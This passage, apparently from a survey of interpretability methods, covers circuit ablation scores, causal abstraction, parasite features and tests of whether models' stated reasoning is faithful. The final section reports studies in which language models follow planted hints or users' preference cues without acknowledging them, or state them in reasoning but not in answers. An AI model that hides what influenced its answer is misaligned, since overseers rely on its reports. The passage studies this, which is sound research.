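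The choice of replacement therefore determines the foil, the alternative against which the model's decision is explained. Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences of the same form with three different names. These averages kept the information that a name should come next, so the test concerned why the model chose "Mary" rather than "John". To explain why the model produced a name at all, the replacement would also have to remove that information, as zeros would. Two scores for the same circuit need not conflict if they concern explanations of different things.

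But that defence doesn't apply to all the variation. Miller and colleagues also found that the score rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages. Nobody who asks why the model chose "Mary" has a particular number of sentences in mind, so this variation is a defect in the measurement.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Scores still depend on what replaces the removed part. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions, which it had found with interchange interventions. Under mean ablation, circuits in two models scored 0.00, while one in a third model scored 0.92. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) extends the work of Miller and colleagues from one such choice to seven. Scores varied less in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for backup heads by removing heads in combination. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and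 1 is perfect, its method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under four kinds of replacement, while removing one head at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753.

The stricter tests remain hard to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied models trained with most of their weights at zero, which makes circuits easier to read. The circuits did well under mean ablation but were not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. In early experiments, activation patching gave good scores more easily, but the researchers found the circuits less satisfying. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

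A retained circuit can also outperform the full model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin, but a larger set of 189 heads alone outperformed the intact model. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that some sets of heads had high retention scores, even though removing them did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. It suggests that such scores can reflect redundancy, or the removal of other heads that were interfering. A score above 100% is therefore a sign that the circuit omits something the model uses, even if that part makes the model worse at the task.

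Selecting circuits by their faithfulness scores is risky. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size from the same automatic search method, and found pairs in which the more faithful circuit did worse on new prompts. For one method, under zero ablation, the more faithful circuit in these pairs performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse.

Another weakness of removal tests is that removing a part can hurt a task simply because the model needs that part for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set of parts of the same size, which is the usual evidence that a circuit matters. They then compared this with removing another task's circuit. For circuits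 made of attention heads and larger blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. With a second method for finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. The result held under both mean ablation and zero ablation. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

To see which parts of a network matter for a particular task rather than for any task, one has to compare the effects of removing them across tasks. Barez and colleagues therefore include specificity in their proposed tests. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on that behaviour and a set of others. If removing a circuit lowers the score by 40 points on its own task and on each of four others, its specificity is 40 ÷ 200 = 0.2.

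The names of the criteria have changed in the meantime. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures faithfulness on a scale from removing everything to removing nothing:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where F(∅) is the score with every component ablated. It calls a circuit complete if removing the circuit does about as much damage as removing everything. This is the completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues for the single case in which K is the whole circuit. It is far cheaper to compute, but a circuit can pass it and still differ from the model when only some of its parts are missing. Barez and colleagues use "completeness" more broadly, for how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for. A report that a circuit is complete means little unless it gives the formula.

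### Unnatural inputs and states

Removing features often produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on. If a tester deletes all but two words of a review, the score may change because information is missing or because a two-word review is unusual. One remedy, a procedure called ROAR, removes the features and trains a new model without them. The new model is trained on such inputs, but the explanation was about the original model.

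Replacing activations with zeros, random noise or averages can cause the same problem inside a network. Suppose a neuron is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest, and the next neuron uses only its absolute value, which is always 1. Mean ablation replaces the first neuron's value with its average, 0, which never occurs. This changes the next neuron's input from 1 to 0 and makes the first neuron's information look important, although the network ignores the sign. Resampling puts in +1 or −1, so the absolute value stays at 1 and the test correctly shows that the information is irrelevant. This is Redwood Research's main reason for resampling.

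Resampling uses activations that the network produces on real inputs, but it can combine them in unnatural ways. A causal scrubbing run that mixes activations from 51 inputs may create a state that no single input would produce. If performance then falls, the hypothesis may be wrong, or the later layers may be reacting to the unusual combination.

Unnatural states can still be useful in tests. The run that revealed m's role in the backup network had both neurons at 0, which never happens in ordinary use, so a tester who allowed only natural states would have missed that role. Such states are acceptable if the explanation concerns how the parts are connected, because the equations hold for any values. But if the explanation concerns what the network does in ordinary use, a result that comes from a response ordinary inputs never trigger is a problem.

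### Production and organisation

Removal tests measure whether something makes a difference to the outcome. The result depends on what replaces it and on what the tester leaves free to respond. Retention tests measure whether something is enough for the outcome against one background. Correspondence tests measure how accurately an explanation can be used to answer a sample of what-if questions. All three are counterfactual in Woodward's sense, but the tester picks the alternatives in advance, so none of them shows which change to the input would have been the nearest.

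Removal and retention tests mostly can't establish production, meaning which parts actually brought about a given output. The retention test gave the idle neuron b a perfect score. The completeness criterion corrected this by including both neurons, which correctly lists the parts that can produce the output but doesn't identify which one did. Identifying it requires Halpern's test, which is not among the three summary scores of Wang and colleagues.

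Removal and retention tests only partly measure how a network's parts are organised. Two researchers who list the same 26 heads but disagree about what each one does will get identical scores for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, because those scores depend only on the list. Cutting single connections tests which parts feed which. Causal scrubbing also tests what information a part carries, but only by checking whether the part treats as equivalent the inputs that the explanation says are equivalent. Matching outputs are even weaker evidence of organisation, particularly for a single decision. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit and a model can agree on one input while computing quite different functions, as 2x and x² agree at x = 2.

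The evidence for how the heads in GPT-2 work together came from other experiments. Wang and colleagues checked, for instance, that each Name Mover Head really copies names. When they simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also predicted that mentioning the right name a second time would cause errors, because the model finds the right name partly by detecting which name occurs twice. When they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model favoured the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

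## When a network counts as running an algorithm

After finding a circuit, researchers still need a way to test whether the network runs a particular algorithm. The leading proposal is to intervene on the network and the algorithm in corresponding ways and check whether the results correspond. If they do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present this relation as the theoretical basis of mechanistic interpretability.

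### Two routes to the same result

The definition treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. An alignment map, written τ, specifies which internal states of the network count as which values of the algorithm's variables. A second map, ω, pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

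τ(network run with i) = algorithm run with ω(i)

For a network to count as running an algorithm, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it. Changing nothing counts as an intervention, so the network and the algorithm must also agree on ordinary runs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the definition with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike in being same or different. Two diamonds and two circles call for a "yes", because both pairs match. So do two mismatched pairs. A matched pair and a mismatched pair call for a "no". An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

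B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, and 0 otherwise

B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, and 0 otherwise

The answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

They also built a small network for the task by hand. Its first hidden layer has four neurons, with activations ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). At most one of the first two can be above zero, so together they add up to a = |x₁ − x₂|. The other two add up to b = |x₃ − x₄|. The remaining layers compute

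output = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

where zero means "yes" and anything above zero means "no". The table gives the results when every input is 0 or 1.

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

An alignment map has to locate B₁ because the network never computes it as a 1 or a 0. Geiger and colleagues assign B₁ to the first two neurons and count it as 1 when their activations are equal. They assign B₂ to the other two neurons in the same way. They call this a constructive abstraction because each variable has a separate group of neurons.

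On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), both pairs differ and the network outputs "yes". Whenever the first pair matches, the first two neurons are both 0. Copying those zeros into the run on (1, 0, 1, 0) is an interchange intervention that replaces "first pair different" with "first pair same". This makes a = 0 and leaves b = 1, so the output becomes 0.01, or "no". The algorithm also gives "no" when B₁ is set to 1 and B₂ stays at 0.

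The match depends on using activations that some input produces. If someone sets the first two neurons to 5, they are still equal, so the rule for B₁ still gives "same". If the second pair is also the same, the algorithm's answer is "yes". But a = 10 and b = 0, so the network outputs 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, or "no". Geiger and colleagues limit constructive abstraction to states that can arise from actual inputs, which excludes this case. A claim that a network runs an algorithm is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which interventions it covers.

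### Scoring an alignment

In a large network, researchers can test only a sample of interventions. They usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

In the pairs network, this score distinguishes algorithms that a comparison of outputs cannot. Suppose someone claims that the first two neurons carry x₁ itself, and that later layers compare it with x₂. This rival algorithm also gives the right answer on all 16 inputs. But copying the two neurons' values from another run actually imports whether that run's first pair matched, whereas under the rival algorithm it would import that run's x₁. The network's output matches the rival's prediction only if x₂ has the same value in both runs, which is true of half the 256 possible pairs of runs. The rival therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing,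 while the original algorithm scores 100%.

Trained networks are rarely as tidy as this one. In earlier work, Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the pairs task and could not find the algorithm by matching each of its variables to a group of neurons. They found it after rotating the axes they used to describe a layer's activations.

A simple case shows why this can be necessary. Suppose a network stores two variables, p and q, in neurons n₁ = p + q and n₂ = p − q. In one run, p = 1 and q = 0, so both neurons equal 1. In a second run, p = 0 and q = 1, so n₁ = 1 and n₂ = −1. Copying n₁ from the second run into the first changes nothing, and copying n₂ changes both variables. To copy p alone, a researcher has to recover p and q from the neurons, set p to 0, and convert back, which sets both neurons to 0.

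Distributed alignment search finds such coordinates automatically. It performs many interchange interventions and adjusts the map by gradient descent, the method used to train networks, until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. Researchers then measure the accuracy on held-out examples. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studies how the language model Llama handles cyclic concepts such as days of the week. In that study, the map is a matrix that picks out a small part of the activation space.

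This search optimises the map for the same score that later serves as evidence, so a flexible enough map may produce the match by itself.

### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate candidate explanations.

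The researchers first looked for circuits and then for what the circuits compute. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. For each circuit, they looked for logic gates consistent with its neurons' activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might run them. This search produced 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

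A neuron can have several interpretations because someone has to decide which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, x₁ + x₂, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if every activation above 0.5 counts as 1, and an AND gate if only those above 1.5 do.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further.

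They count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Two such explanations could still both be true in some cases. The neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ carries enough information for both gates, and a network may pass a variable from one layer to the next, so researchers can find it in either layer. Two algorithms with different intermediate steps are harder to reconcile unless the network runs both side by side, and a perfect score doesn't show whether it does.

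Evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but *Explanation Multiplicity* found that the alternative circuits it studied were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. It found that alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

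*All Circuits Lead to Rome* gives a mathematical reason to expect alternative circuits. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that some with few connections in common must have nearly the same effect on the output. If the model's answer scores well above the others, the small difference between these circuits' effects won't change it. This reasoning seems to imply more alternatives for confident answers rather than fewer, so it is probably an incomplete explanation.

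Proving that an explanation is unique is also much harder than finding one that works. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that a single example shows that some circuit of a given size is sufficient. Showing that no smaller circuit is sufficient requires ruling out every smaller one.

### Any algorithm in any network

A network can pass the test for an algorithm that it doesn't seem to run at all. This is more serious than the earlier problem of determining which of several algorithms a network runs.

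Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the pairs task. Component D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and component D₂ computes the final answer in one step from all four inputs. The output copies D₂ and ignores D₁. No single component records whether the second pair matches, but the two-step algorithm still fits if the researcher takes B₁ to be D₁ and B₂ to be 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal.

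Suppose all four inputs are the same, so D₁ and D₂ are both 1. To change B₁ to 0 while leaving B₂ at 1, the researcher has to change both D₁ and D₂ to 0. The answer then changes from "yes" to "no", as the algorithm requires, but overwriting D₁ alone would have changed nothing. The researcher's intervention, not the circuit, creates the connection between "first pair same" and the answer.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that maps of this kind exist very widely. If there is no limit on how complicated the alignment map may be, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

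- Its possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- It has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- It solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition lets the map work like a lookup table. Each pattern of activations identifies an input, so the map can assign that pattern the value the algorithm's variable has on that input. The third condition ensures that, after an intervention, the map can convert back to activations that lead to the required output. A network that had memorised the multiplication table could therefore count as multiplying by repeated addition. The researcher could even change its "running total", although the map would do the adding.

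The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing complexity. They tested an algorithm for the name task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the sentence, after introducing A and B, has A give something to B or B give something to A. Only the two largest models learned the task, but the most complex maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. These maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on randomly initialised, untrained models. The theorem doesn't cover those models, because they cannot solve the task.

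A small network with random weights gave a similar result on the pairs task, with accuracy above 80%. In the trained version of that network, accuracy with linear maps fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in earlier layers. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps, whose accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. But even the non-linear maps scored about 50% when the hypothesis was that a layer carries the first object itself, apparently because they were still not powerful enough.

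### Putnam's argument

Philosophers raised a version of this problem long before alignment maps existed. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988, and John Searle in 1992, that if running a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost anything runs almost any computation. For example, a rock might pass through four distinct states as it warms, while a simple machine passes through states A, B, A, B. If we label the rock's first and third states A and its second and fourth states B, the rock counts as running the machine's program.

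The usual reply was that a matching sequence isn't enough. David Chalmers also required a system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, with the right causal relations between them. The rock fails this test because its labels don't determine what would have happened from a different starting state. Causal abstraction is a precise version of this requirement. Geiger and colleagues read the 2025 theorem as a stronger triviality argument because it applies even when the mapping has to respect interventions.

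Unlike relabelling the rock's states, which gives nobody any control over the rock, the maps in the theorem give a researcher perfect control over the network's output in terms of the algorithm's variables. However, most of the structure that makes this control possible may come from the map.

### Parasite features

Allowing only simple maps does not always avoid the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can connect things that the network keeps separate.

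Their thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything. They then consider the absurd hypothesis that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb's number.

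A numerical example shows how a map can seem to confirm this. Let g be the inert neuron's value and n the value along the model's own direction for grammatical number. Negative values of n lead to "is" and positive values to "are". Suppose n = −0.5 for singular subjects. The map describes the model by g + n and g − n, and the researcher copies only g + n from one run to another.

| Run | g | n | g + n | g − n | Verb |
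|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| "The woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | is |
| "The man", with g + n from "The woman" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | are |

Copying in the sum from a run on a sentence about a woman makes the verb plural. The two runs had the same value of n, so the entire difference between the sums came from a neuron that the model never uses. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, which combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

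They prove that a linear map can always do this if the groups of inputs are far enough apart and compact enough. Suppose the two groups are at least 2 apart along the separating direction, and activations must move by up to 3 along the steering direction to change the output. The map then has to stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, which also enlarges differences within each group. Differences of at most 0.2 become at most 0.3, which is too small to change the output if every activation starts more than 0.3 from the point where the output changes. A similar theorem with stricter conditions holds for rotations.

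Real models needed no extra neuron. In Pythia 1B, a linear map that stretched only two coordinates after a rotation made the subject's gender control the verb's number. No researcher would believe that the model uses gender this way, but researchers had taken the hypothesis in the second example seriously. When people add two-digit numbers, they carry a one if the last digits add up to more than 9. An interpretability benchmark had proposed that Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for this. If so, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

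Rotations had not revealed a carry variable, but the slightly more flexible map revealed one that worked well under intervention. Sutter and colleagues then plotted the two coordinates it used. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from those without, and the perpendicular diagonal determined whether the answer rose or fell by 10. In a real case of number agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

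They also removed the two coordinates from the model, and its accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of coordinates gave an average accuracy of 99.12%. This suggests that the model barely needs the supposed carry variable, although other components might have compensated, and the drop was slightly larger than in the random controls. The stronger evidence against the carry variable is that the same direction could be linked to changes in the answer other than 10, which no account of carrying would predict. These results don't rule out a carry variable elsewhere in the model, perhaps in a form that linear maps miss.

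An earlier dispute concerned similar cases, which Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called interpretability illusions. In their examples, the map combined a direction that had no effect on the output with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but did not vary on ordinary inputs. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction without a downstream effect is not necessarily a mistake, and that the explanations still let people predict and control the model. Parasite features are a broader class, since both directions may be active and used for other purposes.

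Wu's reply is reasonable if the aim is control, because the map in the table does change the verb. But the claim that the model uses gender to choose the verb is false, as changing the gender neuron alone while holding n at its actual value shows. The same check shows the same problem with D₁ in the second pairs circuit. The check is harder in a real model, because the two directions may interact and later layers may correct for the change.

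### Restricting the maps

The most direct response is to limit what an alignment map may do. Requiring one group of neurons per variable is the strictest option, but it would have missed the algorithm in the trained pairs network. Most researchers allow rotations or other linear maps, reasoning that later layers can easily use information in linear form.

The assumption that networks encode variables linearly does not always hold. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its place in the sequence in the vector's size. A linear map can't separate the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map, but Sutter and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, see strong evidence for non-linear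 encoding in neural networks generally. They call the result a dilemma, because linear maps may miss what a network does, while unrestricted maps can find any algorithm.

Another option is to fix the map in advance, so that no search can fit it to the desired answer. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), the simpler model keeps some of the network's activations, and the map matches each one to itself. This removes the risk that the map does the computing, but the result is a smaller network whose parts someone still has to interpret.

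Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, suggest that mixing variables matters more than non-linearity. They start with a network's features already divided into blocks, one for each concept. They find that only reversible changes of coordinates within a block, however complicated, and certain reorderings preserve every constructive abstraction built on those blocks. Changes that mix blocks can fail. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and new coordinates record y₁, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, so an operation that used to set a fixed value now depends on the network's current state.

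This restriction is principled, and it explains the oddity in the second pairs circuit, where changing B₁ alone required changing both D₁ and D₂. But the theorem applies only once the blocks have been chosen, and in a trained network people often disagree about whether the blocks should be neurons, rotated directions or something else.

Whatever maps they allow, researchers can check how much of a score comes from the map by repeating the search on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of control for interpretability in general. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A complex map's perfect score on a trained Pythia model is little evidence that the model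 runs the algorithm, because the same map scores 100% on a random one. Linear maps did better in that comparison, since their accuracy rose as the model learned the task. A random control may still miss parasite features, which can depend on directions that only training creates.

### Judging an explanation by new cases

Geiger and colleagues instead accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it, and deny that every such alignment explains much. In their view, someone who cares only about one fixed behaviour of one system at one time needs little more than the control that a map provides. But people nearly always want to know what the system will do in untested cases or after more training.

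Suppose a child passes the pairs test with shapes and faces. If she compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also pass with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell them apart. If she fails, that algorithm was a poor account of her ability, even though it fitted every earlier answer. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

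This standard excludes some of the trivial alignments. In the name task, Sutter, Minder and their co-authors found that the complex maps failed on names that had not appeared in training, as a lookup table would, since it has no entry for a new name.

It also excludes the claim that gender controls the verb's number, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman". It less clearly excludes the carry variable. The algorithm with a carry correctly predicts the answers to new sums, and the map worked on sums held back from its training, but the variable the map found seems to play almost no part in the model's addition. Predicting the output correctly supports the algorithm as a whole, but it doesn't show that the researcher has found the right part of the network.

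Llama's mistakes could provide better evidence. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something: the state carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. If Llama uses the proposed carry variable, then on some sums where it fails to carry, the variable should wrongly indicate that no carry is needed. A parasite feature might well indicate the carry correctly even when the answer is wrong. Because Llama's error rate is under 1%, the test would need many sums, but running them takes little compute.

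### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether it matters if a network has more than one valid explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, several explanations of a network are equally acceptable if each supports the predictions and interventions that people need.

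*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* develops this view by treating an explanation as a simplified model that answers a chosen range of questions about the network. Researchers should state the questions, the kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured errors. If several explanations do equally well because the data are too weak to distinguish them, it helps to restrict the kinds of explanation. If they do equally well because the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient, researchers need more targeted interventions.

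The pragmatic view works for different descriptions of the same facts, but not for explanations that imply different results for an untried intervention. One person may think the carry variable affects the answer, and another that it has no effect. Both can accept the high score under interchange interventions, but they expect different results from changing the carry direction alone. At most one of them is right, so a researcher who accepts both explanations has more testing to do.

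Researchers may sometimes be able to compare networks' algorithms without naming them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for running it, and instead tests whether two networks run the same one. The method creates variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If they don't, the two networks probably share an algorithm.

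The first trial used 600 small networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. The networks ran six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks with the same algorithm scored high with one another. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting networks. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits on the name task. On that task, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two.

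These results show that differences in algorithm can have measurable effects even when outputs are nearly identical. But the method requires researchers to know which parts of a network lie outside the circuit before they can safely alter them. If several circuits fit equally well, the choice among them may affect which networks count as running the same algorithm.

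## Testing the reasons a model gives for itself

Language models can also explain their decisions in words. Some write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and most will give reasons afterwards if asked.

Suppose a multiple-choice question includes a professor's opinion that the answer is B, and a model picks B. The model's explanation of its choice may contain three claims, each of which fits one of the philosophical accounts and needs its own test.

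| Claim | Account | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The professor's opinion influenced the answer | Difference-making | Remove the opinion and see whether the answer changes |
| The written steps led to the answer | Mechanistic | Change or delete the steps and see whether the answer changes |
| The model goes along with experts, so it would treat similar questions in the same way | Counterfactual | See whether the explanation helps someone predict the answers to related questions |

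One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, the written steps may have led the model to B, even if it wrote them only because of the professor.

### Planting a hint

To test whether a model reports what influenced its answer, researchers need to know at least one thing that did, and the simplest way is to add an influence themselves. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

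Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that option, and another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate averaged 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

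These rates depend heavily on how the hints are worded and how the reasoning is scored. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in the earlier test, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A second scoring method, which searched for keywords first and sent unclear cases to three other models, raised the overall average to 82.6% and the rate for hints that cited a professor from 53.9% to 97.3%. A keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, even without a statement that the professor's opinion affected the answer.

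How often a model appears to acknowledge a hint also depends on whether people read its reasoning or its final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought in Young's study acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that only 0.5% of cases mentioned the hint in the answer but not in the reasoning. In a test of closed models on medical questions, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that misleading hints changed between 72% and 82% of answers. Claude acknowledged these hints about half the time, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

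Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They looked for an explicit decision to tailor the answer in the model's reasoning, since a model can mention a user's politics once and then adopt them without saying so. They gave 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, clues to a user's preferences. Some clues were in the user's message and others in data returned by a tool, such as an email search. Some summarised the preference, while others required the model to infer it from raw emails or browsing history.

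All 15 models stated the decision less often when the clue came through a tool than when it came in a user message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. But a model that rarely follows clues has little influence to report, so Gema and colleagues also calculated how often a model follows a clue without saying so. If it follows half the clues and states the decision in 20% of those cases, this rate is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. The OLMo models seldom followed clues from tools, so their rate was low even though they almost never stated the decision.

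Prompting models to attribute information to its source had mixed results. The gap between the unreported influence of tools and that of user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models followed more clues from user messages without saying so.

Hint tests also miss preemption. They usually apply the but-for test, counting a hint as influential only if the answer changes. If the hint names the option the model would have chosen anyway, the model may copy the hint instead of working out the answer, and the test will not count this as influence.

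Planted hints also reveal little about what influences a model's answers to ordinary questions. To address this, Katie Matton and colleagues proposed a measure in 2025 called causal concept faithfulness, which compares the concepts an explanation cites with the concepts that affect the answer. They identify the concepts that affect the answer by changing one concept in the question at a time. If changing a patient's sex changes the diagnosis but the model cites only symptoms, the explanation scores poorly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects that changing single concepts misses how they interact. It also reports that the method produced patients with medically inconsistent details when applied to breast cancer records.

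### Editing the written reasoning

A model's chain of thought is part of its input when it generates an answer, so the reasoning could well affect the answer. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rewording it. The answer often stayed the same, though its dependence on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks.

If deleting a model's written reasoning leaves its answer unchanged, the result is hard to interpret, for the same reason that ablation was misleading in the backup network. The model may have used the written steps the first time, then solved the problem without them once they were deleted.

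A changed answer is more informative. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists that nearly always include a certain item, such as Einstein among the greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence rejecting the item into each model's reasoning and let the model continue. The share of lists with the item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason given. Text in the chain of thought can therefore control an answer. Ordinary reasoning may have less influence, because the inserted sentence was a direct instruction and some versions gave hatred of humans as the reason.

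Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used reasoning that models had written themselves and separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer, given a question x and reasoning c. Let x′ be the question with the hint added, and c′ the reasoning the model writes after seeing the hint.

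direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 0.3. Leaving the hint out but using the reasoning the model wrote with the hint raises it to 0.6. The direct effect of the hint is then 0.2 and the indirect effect is 0.5, so most of its influence goes through the written reasoning.

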